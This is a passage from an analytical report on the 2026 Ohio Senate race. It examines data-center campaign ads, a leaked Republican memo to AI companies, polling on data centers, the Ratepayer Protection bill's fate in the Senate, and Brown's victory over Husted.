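Brown joined a national trend that had begun before his first ad. NPR counted a handful of ads mentioning data centers in January, then 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. The monthly figures add up to more than the number of separate ads, so an ad that ran in two months apparently counts in both.

Ad spending from January to August exceeded $45 million, split almost evenly between the parties. Republicans and their supporters spent over $22 million on 67 ads, and Democrats and theirs spent over $21 million on 127, so Republicans spent about twice as much per ad. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where much of the advertising attacked Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, who lost the party's runoff for governor in June. The Republican total is therefore weak evidence of how the party planned to campaign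 against Democrats in the fall.

Some Republicans used the issue much as Brown did. A committee supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, paid more than $2.5 million for an ad in which he promised to protect families from data centers that raise utility rates. That ad cost almost half as much as all the Senate advertising on the subject through August. Husted's record would have made it difficult for him to run a similar ad, and NPR found that he wasn't airing any ads about data centers.

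Candidates for governor and their supporters accounted for about $32 million of the national total, and House races for $8 million. Senate candidates had less reason to raise the subject, since the federal government has little say in whether a data center gets built. Ohio was a rare exception, largely because Husted had promoted the industry for six years as lieutenant governor.

Counts of the advertising vary widely depending on which ads are included. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) also used AdImpact's data but reported only $7.6 million by early September, probably because it left out ads that mention data centers in passing. The ads it counted had aired 15,000 times, including 5,100 times in July and 7,100 in August, so about four-fifths of the airings came in the two months when Brown was running his ads.

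*AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads in 2026* (Greenwood, 2026) cites an Absecon Group analysis that found more than 700 candidates had run online ads about data centers by late September. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) puts total spending on ads about data centers at $173 million by October 31, nearly four times NPR's figure for the first eight months. Campaigns always spend most heavily in the fall, but a different method of counting may explain part of the increase.

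Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) takes the volume of advertising as a sign that the message worked. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found Democrats using messages about the industry in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, and only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It argues that so many campaigns would not have chosen a bad message, because campaigns test messages carefully before spending money on them. That is reasonable evidence that the message polled well, but campaigns also copy one another, and voters can agree with an ad without changing their vote.

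## The Republican memo of August 18, 2026

Brown had been airing data center ads for about six weeks when the NRSC sent AI companies a one-page memo about them, titled "Ohio Data Center Risk" and dated Tuesday, August 18. The committee told the companies that Husted could lose his seat over data centers, that only the industry could repair its own reputation, and that politicians everywhere would turn against the industry if he lost.

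Axios published the story before six the next morning and posted a copy of the memo. Isenstadt (2026), in *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*, wrote that the memo had gone to "top AI companies". ABC News also obtained it and described the recipients as AI companies operating in Ohio. Signal Ohio and NPR each obtained a copy too, and MPR News (2026) carried NPR's story. No outlet named the companies or the person who leaked the memo. Someone at the committee or at any of the companies could have leaked it, so the committee can't have been confident that it would stay private.

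### The "dead heat"

The committee began by calling the race a dead heat. It based this on a private poll that it didn't publish, so outsiders can't check the sample or the questions.

Public polling looked worse for Husted. *Economic anxiety and candidate concerns define Ohio Senate race* (Blanton, 2026) reported that Brown led by 53 percent to 45 in a Fox News poll of 1,008 registered voters, conducted from August 6 to 10.

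A Fox News poll had found exactly the same result at the start of June (*Ohio Senate and Governor*, 2026). A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly surveyed 1,015 registered voters chosen at random from the state voter file. Three-quarters of them spoke to an interviewer by phone, and the rest answered online.

Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points on a candidate's share, or about 6 points on the gap between two candidates, so a single 8-point lead could come from a fairly close race. Two in a row are harder to explain by chance, though both could share a bias in how Fox finds or weights its respondents. Other pollsters' results were better for Husted, and polling averages in mid-July showed a rough tie.

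Brown led Husted by 10 points among people who said they would definitely vote in Fox's August poll, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*. The committee may have been counting only likely voters, but that would not have helped Husted in this poll.

A dead heat was also the most useful result for the committee to report, because few donors want to spend money on a race that is already lost, and a candidate with a comfortable lead doesn't need their help.

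### The "new ingredient"

*How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026) quotes the committee's next line: "The new ingredient (and the new problem) is data centers." The committee told the companies that Brown had bought more than 6,000 points of television advertising for his three ads. One point is an audience equal to 1 percent of the viewers in a market. At 6,000 points, the average viewer would have seen the ads about 60 times, or 10 times a week since early July.

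Husted fell behind before Brown's first data center ad, which suggests that data centers were not the new problem. He led Brown by 50 to 44 in an Emerson College poll in August 2025, according to Innovation Ohio's *Polling Insights for Communicators* (2025). By Fox's June poll, he trailed by 8 points. Comparing different pollsters is risky, but a 14-point swing is probably too large to be only a difference in method.

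The June poll also suggests other reasons for Husted's trouble. Trump was unpopular with 57 percent of Ohio voters, and 46 percent were extremely or very concerned that Husted was too close to him. Fifty-three percent viewed Brown favorably, compared with 41 percent for Husted. Brown's lead was 7 points larger than that of Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, who led by 1 point. In 2024, Brown outperformed his party's presidential margin in Ohio by almost the same amount.

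Brown's lead was the same after a month of data center ads as before it. The ads may still have helped him, because Republicans were advertising heavily against him over the same weeks and he might have lost ground without an attack of his own. The polls don't support the committee's account, but they are too imprecise to settle whether the ads worked, because sampling error alone could hide a change of 8 or 9 points in the lead.

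Ohioans' dislike of data centers wasn't new either. In March, 82 percent of voters in Ohio Environmental Council's *Ohio Survey Results 2026* (2026) agreed that AI and data centers were driving up household energy costs. The true figure may be lower, because the council is an advocacy group and people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. In Bowling Green State University's *Survey of 1000 Ohio Registered Voters, April 2026 Toplines* (Alexander, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the poll cited earlier, about three in five had an unfavorable view of a data center in their hometown.

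For most voters, the new part was probably Husted's connection to the industry, but Downs writes that cleveland.com had already called him "the face of data centers" in March, four months before Brown's first ad. Brown's campaign may therefore have borrowed the phrase, and the ad's wording, "He's been called," may have been accurate.

### The "anchor"

The committee's boldest claim was that data centers were hurting Husted "more than any other thing in this race". Its evidence was a private test of campaign messages. According to the passage Gizmodo quotes, Brown's attack was "significantly more effective than traditional messaging tracts" because it told voters something new about a subject they cared about.

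Campaigns usually test messages by reading several attacks to voters and asking how much each one bothers them, or by asking how they would vote before and after hearing one. Both methods work well for choosing between ads but less well for predicting an election, where voters also hear the other side and forget much of what they hear. The committee didn't describe its method or give numerical results.

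Such a test could support the claim that data centers were Brown's best attack, but not the committee's broader conclusion that they were Husted's biggest problem in the race. A pollster can compare one ad with another but can't test how Husted would do without an unpopular president.

In June, Fox asked voters to choose the issue that mattered most to their Senate vote. Inflation and high prices came first with 43 percent, compared with 12 percent for healthcare. Inflation was still first in August, with 40 percent. Data centers weren't among the eight choices in June, and Fox published no figure on them in August. These results make it hard to believe that data centers mattered more than prices in general. They don't refute the committee's claim, though, because a voter angry about data centers and electricity bills might well have answered "inflation".

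About four in ten voters in a national Quinnipiac poll that June said AI data centers were important to their vote for the US House, according to *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026). That is a lot of people for an issue that had barely featured in campaigns a year earlier. However, voters could name several issues, so they didn't have to choose data centers over another one.

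### The "toxic brand"

The committee's claim that the industry had a "toxic brand" was better supported. Several pollsters had asked Americans about data centers by then, and opponents outnumbered supporters in most of the results.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people were asked about | Opposed | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | A new data center in their community | 49% | – |
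| Gallup | March | AI data centers in their area | 71% | 27% |
| Fox News (Ohio only) | May 28–June 1 | A data center in their area to support AI | 65% | 32% |
| Echelon Insights | June | An AI data center in their neighborhood | 62% | 27% |
| Annenberg | Summer | A new data center in their community | 61% | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos | By August | The rapid construction of AI data centers | 64% | 33% |

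*How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, by Desjardins and Anderson, reports the figures from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Common Dreams reports the Echelon result, and SiliconANGLE reports the Reuters result, which is based on 4,531 people.

Annenberg and Gallup polls taken at almost the same time differed by 22 points. Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers, and the two polls may have offered different answer choices. Following one pollster over time is therefore safer than comparing two. Annenberg's 12-point rise in a few months is good evidence that opinion was turning against the industry quickly.

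Most of the questions were about building nearby, and people often object to having something next door that they accept elsewhere. Echelon found that only 34 percent would welcome a nuclear power plant in their neighborhood, though more than would welcome a data center. But Reuters and Ipsos didn't ask about people's own neighborhoods, and 64 percent were opposed anyway. The word "rapid" may have raised that number a little. In the same poll, 77 percent worried that AI would increase their electricity bills.

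Fox's June poll has the advantage of surveying Ohioans, and the pollsters published the question's exact wording: "Would you favor or oppose building a data center in your area", followed by a phrase saying the center would support AI. Sixty-five percent of Ohio respondents were opposed, in line with the national results. Ohioans were apparently no angrier about data centers than other Americans, so what set Ohio apart was Husted's record and Brown's decision to attack it.

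Forty-one percent of Ohio voters were strongly against a local data center, and only 9 percent were strongly for one. Genesee Sun (2026) adds that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed. Many opponents planned to vote for Husted. Even if all of the 55 percent of Fox's respondents who did not back him opposed a local data center, at least another 10 percent of the sample must have opposed one and backed him anyway. Brown hoped to win some of these voters, but their answers show that disliking data centers didn't by itself turn people against Husted.

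According to *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* (Zhang, 2026), the committee also wrote that Americans were "still making up their minds". This seems at odds with a toxic brand, but the June poll gives it some support, since 47 percent of Ohio voters were only "somewhat" for or against, although just 3 percent had no opinion. The "somewhat" voters might have been open to persuasion, though Annenberg's trend suggests they were moving away from the industry.

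### The Democrat who would lose to China

The committee offered one hopeful finding. "By overwhelming margins", it wrote, Americans preferred a Republican who would allow data centers only in communities that approved them in a local vote, and only if the centers paid for their own power, water and other utilities. The alternative was a Democrat who would stop all construction, "which will cause America to lose the AI race to China". Downs quotes the comparison in full.

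The question's wording made it hard for respondents to choose the Democrat. The Republican's position combined two popular conditions, local consent and no cost to the neighbors, and the question mentioned no drawback. For the Democrat's position, the question presented losing to China as a known result rather than a prediction, so respondents who thought a pause was sensible had to choose that outcome too.

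The wording also makes the answer difficult to interpret. Respondents may have liked the local vote, wanted companies to pay their own bills, feared China, or preferred the Republican because they were Republicans themselves. To learn which of these mattered, a pollster would have to ask about each separately, with and without the party labels. The committee gave no percentages, and it referred to "the American people" even though the memo was about Ohio.

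The question can still be useful to a campaign. Parties often test the most favorable version of their own position against the least attractive version of their opponent's to see whether a line of attack is worth using. That use doesn't justify reporting the answer as what Americans prefer.

The description didn't fit Brown, who hadn't backed even a temporary moratorium. On the day the memo leaked, his campaign told Downs that Ohioans "should get to decide if data centers are built in their community". He also wanted data centers to pay for their electricity. His position was close to that of the Republican in the question, but he didn't call for a mandatory local vote.

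Husted didn't call for one either. In a late-July interview with WYSU, he said local governments and residents should decide, which could mean a town council vote. A fair question about Ohio would have described two candidates who both wanted local control and wanted companies to pay for their power. One had spent six years recruiting data centers, and the other had welcomed one in 2015. The results would probably have been much less encouraging for the committee.

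A few Democrats came closer to the committee's description. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, had called for state and federal moratoriums. But his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, endorsed a one-year moratorium the same week as the memo, so the comparison soon stopped fitting the race even there.

### What the companies were supposed to do

The committee said that campaigns and parties could not fix the industry's image, and that the companies had to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". It warned that data centers would continue to dominate the race until the companies did so.

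The question of who pays was hard for any advertiser to answer because Ohioans were paying part of the cost through higher electricity bills and lost sales tax. The companies could have offered to cover more, but explaining the costs better might have made people angrier.

The committee's own poll comparison also undercut its argument. If voters overwhelmingly preferred a Republican who supported local votes and made companies pay, Husted could have adopted that position in full without waiting for the industry to become popular. His difficulty was his record, which no company could change.

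### A diagnosis or a request for money

Most people who commented on the memo thought the committee wanted the companies to spend money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a republished New York Times story, calls it a "desperate plea" for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign. Signal Ohio read it similarly.

Katie Harbath, who used to work at the NRSC, called the memo a "bat signal to outside groups", according to Gizmodo. Super PACs have to act independently of campaigns, so campaigns sometimes put advice where they can read it. An outside group could learn from the memo how heavily Brown was advertising, which of his messages was working and what Republicans should say in reply. This would give someone at the committee a reason to leak it, though nobody has shown that anyone there did.

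The memo didn't explicitly ask for a contribution; reporters inferred the request. The lack of an explicit request isn't strong evidence against their interpretation, because federal law restricts how national party committees can solicit money for outside groups, and a warning about the consequences of losing avoids those restrictions.

Tech donors had money to give. Leading the Future, the industry's largest political group, had raised at least $140 million, according to Gizmodo, and Elon Musk was reportedly planning to spend about $200 million on the midterms. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) quotes a Republican operative who thought the party already had enough. The operative accused Republican groups of trying to "shake down these tech companies" while holding on to money they had already raised from them, and pointed to the NRSC. The operative was anonymous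 and may have been speaking for clients or against rivals, but a Republican had little reason to invent a complaint that embarrassed the party.

The memo would also have been useful if Husted lost, because it blamed the industry in advance. The committee didn't mention Husted's and the president's weak favorability ratings, or that Ohio Republicans had written and kept the tax break. Husted had been making a similar argument. He told WYSU in July that the companies had "earned that backlash" by doing a terrible job of explaining their value.

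There are still good reasons to think the committee believed what it wrote. AI executives had their own polls, and they and top Republicans told Isenstadt that those polls showed data centers to be about as popular as spent nuclear waste, so the committee couldn't easily have fooled the executives about public opinion. The committee also hurt its own side by admitting that Brown's main attack was working. WCPO reported that Democrats were soon raising money off the leaked memo, and Brown's campaign could now quote Republicans in support of its message.

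A request for money is also more persuasive when the problem is real. The committee probably both found that Brown's ads tested well and wanted the industry to pay for the response. The claims that the race was tied and that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else call for the most caution, because the committee had reason to exaggerate them and gave no figures for them.

### The warning about other states

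The committee warned that unless the companies changed voters' minds quickly, the campaign against data centers would "expand far beyond Ohio". It had already spread to other states. In July, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers. On August 18, the date on the memo, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order restricting developers. The same day, Chuck Gray won a Republican House primary in Wyoming after promising in his ads to "stop data centers".

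After the leak, more Republicans spoke out against data centers. Some of them can't have been responding to the memo, although Northeastern University's *Republicans turn on data centers after GOP warns of election risk* presents it that way. On August 19, the day Axios published its story, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan began airing an ad about his vote against data center subsidies, so he must have made the ad earlier. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas was publicizing an order he had already given. These Republicans had probably seen the same kind of polling as the committee.

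The committee's more specific prediction was about what politicians would conclude from the result in Ohio. It described what would happen if Husted lost "and data centers get the blame", which could happen even if data centers didn't cause the loss. Politicians act on the explanation they believe, and testing one properly often takes months. By putting its explanation in writing 11 weeks before the vote, the committee made people more likely to accept it if Husted lost.

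### How people reacted

Neither Husted's campaign nor the NRSC answered WCPO's request for comment. Amy Natoce, a spokeswoman for Husted, spoke to Downs and didn't dispute the memo. She defended Husted's Senate bill on data centers' power costs and said Brown had done nothing about the issue in three decades in Congress and was "suddenly pretending to care".

Brown's campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, said Husted was begging "special-interest buddies and corporate friends" to rescue him. The request had come from the NRSC, which was working to elect Husted, not from Husted himself. Eisenhauer also said Husted had "caused" Ohio's soaring utility rates, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence. The Ohio Democratic Party's spokesman, Tony Wen, told ABC News that voters would hold Husted accountable for their higher bills.

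Hochul called the NRSC's appeal "tone deaf" and said it wasn't the US Senate's role to tell companies how to market their products. She had a point about the tone, but the NRSC is a party organization with no role in government.

Some technology investors agreed with the committee that the industry had explained itself badly. "This is a powder keg," Chamath Palihapitiya wrote on X, adding that AI companies had "failed miserably in doing the basics". Gavin Baker, another investor, later tried to make the industry's case, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared his argument. According to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), Baker argued that new cooling systems use much less fresh water, that special tariffs protect other customers, and that property taxes can outweigh lost sales tax. His best example was Quincy, Washington, where data centers account for more than half of the local property-tax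 base.

Baker's arguments were weaker in Ohio, where AEP's large-load tariff did nothing about capacity prices and Google's data center near Lima will be exempt from most of its property tax.

Trump, who praised data centers at the White House on the day of the leak, agreed that they "could use a little public relations help". James Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, told Bedayn and his colleagues that the White House seemed "tone deaf at best" to what other Republican candidates needed.

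On August 31 Trump went further, writing on Truth Social, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." He said communities that refused data centers would end up "backwards and poor". He was scolding the voters the NRSC had wanted someone to persuade. In Annenberg's summer poll, 54 percent of Republicans opposed a new data center in their own community.

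## How Husted and his allies answered, July to November 2026

Husted answered Brown's ads by saying that data centers should pay for their own electricity. He had introduced a Senate bill on the subject four weeks before the NRSC sent its memo, and he had taken this position before Brown's first ad. On a visit to the Ohio Statehouse in February 2026, he said data centers should be "producing their own electricity so that it doesn't hit ratepayers" and recycling all their water, according to WCPO.

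### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies made five commitments:

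1. Build, bring or buy the new power their data centers need, and pay its full cost.
2. Pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment that serve their data centers.
3. Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power.
4. Hire and train workers in the communities where they build.
5. Work with grid operators, and make backup generators available during shortages whenever possible.

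Husted joined Trump for the White House event. *Husted attends roundtable with president on lowering energy costs* (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Requiring companies to fund their own power protects working people from higher bills." Trump had called the pledge "mandatory", but Inside Climate News pointed out that it was voluntary, unlike a law or a federal regulation, so it didn't require companies to do anything.

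The confusion may have come partly from a presidential proclamation issued the same day. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), Trump declared that the pledge carried out national policy and that seven companies had accepted its terms. He gave no instructions to any agency, set no penalty for breaking the pledge and named no specific law that would let him enforce it.

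Parts of the pledge could become binding if companies signed contracts with utilities or if state regulators approved new rates. AEP Ohio's large-load tariff was already binding in this way. But PUCO had ordered the tariff eight months before the pledge, over the opposition of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The proclamation also described the pledge as a guarantee that data centers would not increase household electricity costs. Ohio households had been paying higher capacity prices since the previous June. PJM had already held the auctions that set those prices through May 2028, so a promise about future power plants could not undo them. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy market experts expected that the pledge would not protect ordinary customers.

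The administration expanded the pledge in July to include utilities and others. Several new signers described it as something they were already doing. Indiana Michigan Power, a sister company of AEP Ohio, said in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026) that it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking". The pledge had more than 300 signers by September but was no more enforceable than before.

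### The bill of July 20

Husted introduced his Ratepayer Protection Act on July 20, the same day that Parks reported on Brown's two new data center ads. Brown's ads may have persuaded Husted to sponsor a Senate version, but the bill's contents were older. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, had introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) on June 18, before Brown's first ad. Husted's text is almost identical to a House committee draft dated June 30, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026).

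Husted's bill would add a 22nd standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. In that law, Congress lists standards for electricity rates and asks state regulators to consider each one. The existing standards cover subjects such as charging more at busy times of day and crediting customers for power they generate themselves.

The U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would apply only to new "large-load customers", which need at least 100 megawatts at a single site, mainly for computing, and request or sign an electricity contract after the bill becomes law. That is about as much power as 80,000 homes use. AEP Ohio's tariff starts at 25 megawatts, so it covers many data centers that the bill would leave out. Developers couldn't avoid the bill's threshold by dividing a campus into several buildings, because the threshold applies to the whole site, but they could avoid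 it by spreading their servers over several smaller sites.

Under the standard, a utility would have to charge these customers the "full, incremental cost" of any new power plants, transmission lines or local equipment needed to serve them. In the earlier example of a 250-megawatt data center that adds $50 million a year to a utility's costs, the data center would pay only $30 million under uniform rates, and other customers would pay the remaining $20 million. Husted's standard would make the data center pay at least the full $50 million, so other customers would pay no more than they did before it arrived.

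The data center would still owe these costs if it closed early or stopped buying power. The utility would also have to get a contribution or financial guarantee from the data center before starting work. These rules address AEP Ohio's worry that it would build expensive lines for data centers that never open.

### Would states have to adopt it?

The bill would require state regulators only to consider the standard, not adopt it. They would have a year from the bill's enactment to begin and two years to finish. Utilities that no state commission regulates, such as many city-owned ones, would have to consider the standard themselves.

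The 1978 law then requires regulators to give public notice, hold a hearing and publish a written decision based on the evidence. They may decide that a standard isn't appropriate. Even if they decide that it is, they may decline to adopt it as long as they publish their reasons.

Under the U.S. Code, a state that missed the deadline would have to consider the standard in the first rate case that began more than three years after enactment. Neither section provides for a fine or a federal takeover. Anyone taking part in a rate case could insist that regulators consider the standard, which might help a consumer group facing a reluctant commission, but the group couldn't force the commission to adopt it.

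Husted's office described the bill's procedure correctly but overstated its effect. The Office of Sen. Jon Husted's *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026) says the bill would "require states to consider" standards. The next sentence says it "ensures" that large customers will pay instead of families and small businesses, although the bill guarantees only a hearing on the standards.

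Congress often asks state regulators to consider a policy because the Constitution generally prevents it from ordering them to adopt one. It could have regulated the utilities or the data centers directly, though, as Democrats later proposed.

### What the bill could have done for Ohio

The bill would have changed little for AEP Ohio, which serves most of the state's large data centers. It exempts a utility from the deadlines if its state has already adopted a comparable standard or held a proceeding to consider one. PUCO's work on the large-load tariff in 2025 would probably have qualified, so the commission would have had no deadline to do anything more. The bill also wouldn't have applied to the nearly 18,000 megawatts of data centers that already had agreements with AEP, unless they signed new ones.

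It could have been more useful elsewhere in Ohio, where PUCO would have had to consider the standard for utilities without a similar tariff. If PUCO had adopted the standard, new data centers there would have paid for more of the lines built for them.

The capacity price is the hardest part of the electric bill to change because PJM sets it in a wholesale market, and the 1978 law doesn't apply to wholesale electricity sales.

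The bill might have helped with it indirectly. Utilities in Virginia own power plants, and regulators could have adopted the standard and made data centers pay for new ones. Those plants would have added supply to the same market that serves Ohio, so some of the benefit to Ohio households might have depended on what Virginia's regulators decided.

Voters wouldn't have seen any benefit from the bill soon. If it had become law at the end of September, states would have had until the fall of 2028 to decide, when this Senate seat is next up for election.

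### "It's not really a shift"

Husted continued to defend data centers after introducing the bill. "If you're connected to a wire, you're using the data center," he said on a conservative podcast on July 22. He added that "when we look in the mirror, we are the problem", according to Sivaraman's article *Ohio US Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*, as republished by The Highland County Press. Nearly everyone does use data centers, but telling voters that they were the problem was an odd way to calm people who blamed the companies for their electric bills.

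Later that month he told WYSU that the industry had "earned that backlash" and that Ohio should stop awarding the data center tax break. When Spectrum News asked about his apparent change of position, he said, "It's not really a shift," according to NPR. He said he had always held the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes, and he pointed to his efforts to have them hire locally.

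Husted's position on electricity had been fairly consistent since February. It had been less clear in December 2024, when he welcomed the power plants and transmission lines that data centers would need but did not say who would pay for them.

Husted changed his mind about the tax break. The change was reasonable, because the tax break's real cost had become public only that spring, and he could have said so. His answer about property taxes didn't address the sales tax. Property taxes were also a weak example, because local governments often waived much of them too.

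Talking Points Memo's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him* (2026) compared Husted's new position with old press releases and ribbon-cuttings, and counted him among Republicans "scrambling to change course". That description is a little unfair on electricity but about right on the tax break.

### The case against Brown

Republicans mainly answered Brown by calling him a hypocrite, saying he had welcomed Amazon in 2015 and done nothing in Congress about data centers.

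The reply was somewhat persuasive, but voters who disliked data centers might well conclude that both men had been wrong and that Husted had been wrong for longer.

Brown told WCPO that Husted could have put guardrails in place when he helped run the state. As lieutenant governor, Husted couldn't have imposed them alone, but he could have argued for them publicly.

DeWine defended his former running mate's work, telling WCPO that data centers were valuable to the state's economy and that people who complain about them "don't realize they're using them every day". Husted also argued that data centers bring construction jobs and broaden the tax base in rural areas. He had a point about the tax base, even where local governments gave large exemptions, because a quarter of the property tax on a data center is probably worth far more to a school district than all the tax on the farmland it replaced.

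Both candidates wanted communities to decide whether to accept data centers, so local choice gave Husted a defense but not a way to attack.

In NPR's reporting, an anonymous Republican operative said the answer that polled best was to allow data centers "as long as they pay for their own energy". This was Husted's stated position and the subject of his bill, but he wasn't advertising it when NPR checked, perhaps because any ad about data centers would remind voters of his record.

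The operative also said the party wasn't commenting publicly because its members disagreed. Husted wanted conditions on new data centers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan wanted a moratorium, and Trump was telling communities to stop objecting. Husted had tied his answer to Trump's pledge, so he couldn't easily distance himself from the president on the issue.

The AI companies had the same difficulty. The memo asked them to explain who pays for data centers, but they had already answered publicly in the March pledge, and Ohioans' bills were still rising.

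### The Senate blocks the bill

The House passed Evans and Castor's version by 417 votes to 3 on September 16. Husted tried to get it through the Senate the next day by asking for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports that Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, objected. He said Congress needed to pass "real legislation, with real teeth", and asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other senator, objected to that request.

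| | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Ratepayer Protection Act | Heinrich's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Companies that signed | New data centers of 100 megawatts or more | AI companies and other very large users |
| What they would pay for | New power supply and delivery equipment | Upgrades to power plants, transmission and local lines | The grid infrastructure they need |
| Legal force | None | States must consider the standard but can reject it | Companies must pay |

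Heinrich's bill also offered the companies reliable transmission service if they paid for grid upgrades. He wanted Congress to go further and make developers consult communities, save water and use clean energy and batteries.

Husted argued for his bill partly as a way to keep data centers coming. If Americans believed that each new one would raise their bills, he said, communities would reject them, "construction will slow and China will gain ground". He was candid about this aim, which put him at odds with the people in Adams County or Ashville who wanted construction to slow.

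Republican leaders brought the bill back on September 30. A cloture vote to end debate on whether to take up the bill failed 57 to 43, three short of the 60 votes needed, as reported in Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The four Democrats who voted yes were Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Republicans had 53 seats, so all of them must have voted yes too.

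Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said data centers should have to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim". Schumer's description was accurate about the states' obligations. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026) also reported that Democrats thought the bill didn't go far enough.

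John Thune, the Republican leader, said Democrats only wanted to deny his party a win in an election year. His argument was a good one, since almost every House Democrat had just voted for the same bill. The bill was weak, but it could still have been better than none because it would have made regulators hold hearings. Democrats also had an obvious reason to deny Husted an accomplishment, since Roll Call ranked him the most vulnerable senator in the country.

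But Republicans had their own reasons for the timing of the vote. Senators were about to leave Washington to campaign, and Husted could campaign on either a new law or a Democratic refusal to pass one. National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reports that Democrats dismissed the bill as little more than political messaging. Moreno's objection to Heinrich's bill suggests that Republicans were no more willing than Democrats to accept the other side's version.

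Before the vote, Husted told the Senate that the bill was "the only path that we can take today" to lower electricity prices. The standard applied only to future data centers, so it would not have lowered prices. At best, it could have kept some new costs off people's bills.

Senators went home with the bill stalled. It will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3 unless the Senate passes it first.

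The debate in Ohio had hardly changed. Two days before the vote, The Times Leader reported that the candidates still disagreed about who was responsible for the projects already under way and whether Ohio should keep paying to attract more. It presented the tax break as a dispute between Husted and Brown, although Husted had said two months earlier, in July, that the state should stop awarding it.

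## The November result and whether data centers explain it

Brown beat Husted by 250,273 votes out of almost 4.7 million. Secretary of State Frank LaRose certified the result on December 4, the last day the law allowed.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sherrod Brown (Democrat) | 2,354,302 | 50.24% |
| Jon Husted (Republican) | 2,104,029 | 44.90% |
| Bill Redpath (Libertarian) | 130,892 | 2.79% |
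| Greg Levy (independent) | 96,506 | 2.06% |
| Write-ins | 372 | 0.01% |

Turnout was 59.2 percent of registered voters. The VW Independent calls the number of ballots a record, which must mean a record for a midterm, since more Ohioans vote in presidential years. Counties were still auditing their counts in December, and LaRose can amend the certification if they find mistakes. A recount in Lucas County had already found more than 2,500 missing votes and changed the winner of a state House race. Changing the Senate result would take about a hundred errors of that size, all favoring Brown.

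Brown won by 5.3 points, but the race looked closer on election night. With 88 percent of the estimated vote counted, he led by only 48.5 percent to 46.6 percent, according to Stevenson. He must have won the remaining ballots by roughly 63 percent to 32 percent, probably because the big cities were slow to count. The main polling averages had put his lead at 2 or 3 points.

*Sherrod Brown flips Senate seat in Ohio for Democrats* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that both sides and their allies spent more than $500 million. Stevenson gives the same figure for advertising alone, so one of the two descriptions is probably inaccurate. Outside groups had spent over $200 million for Husted by late October and $97 million for Brown. Brown's own campaign had spent $64 million by the middle of that month, four times as much as Husted's. Brown's money went further because candidates pay lower rates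 for television time than outside groups do, but on these figures Husted's side had still spent roughly $55 million more, so he didn't lose for lack of money.

### How many voters decided it

Husted would have won if 125,137 of Brown's voters had chosen him instead. That is about one in 19 of Brown's voters, or 2.7 percent of everyone who voted. The number is half the margin because each switch takes a vote from Brown and gives one to Husted. Without any switching, Husted would have needed twice as many of Brown's voters to stay home. Brown would still have won by more than 22,000 votes if everyone who chose the minor candidates, Redpath and Levy, had backed Husted.

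Several causes can each be decisive in a race like this. Suppose Trump's unpopularity added 12 points to Brown's margin, Brown's reputation added 6 and data centers added 6. Husted would have won if any one of these had been missing, so people who name different causes as decisive can all be right.

Brown won by 5.3 points, so data centers decided the race only if they moved the margin toward him by at least that much. If they added only 3 points, he would have won by about 2 points without them. Many other factors also moved the margin that year.

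### Husted and the other Republicans

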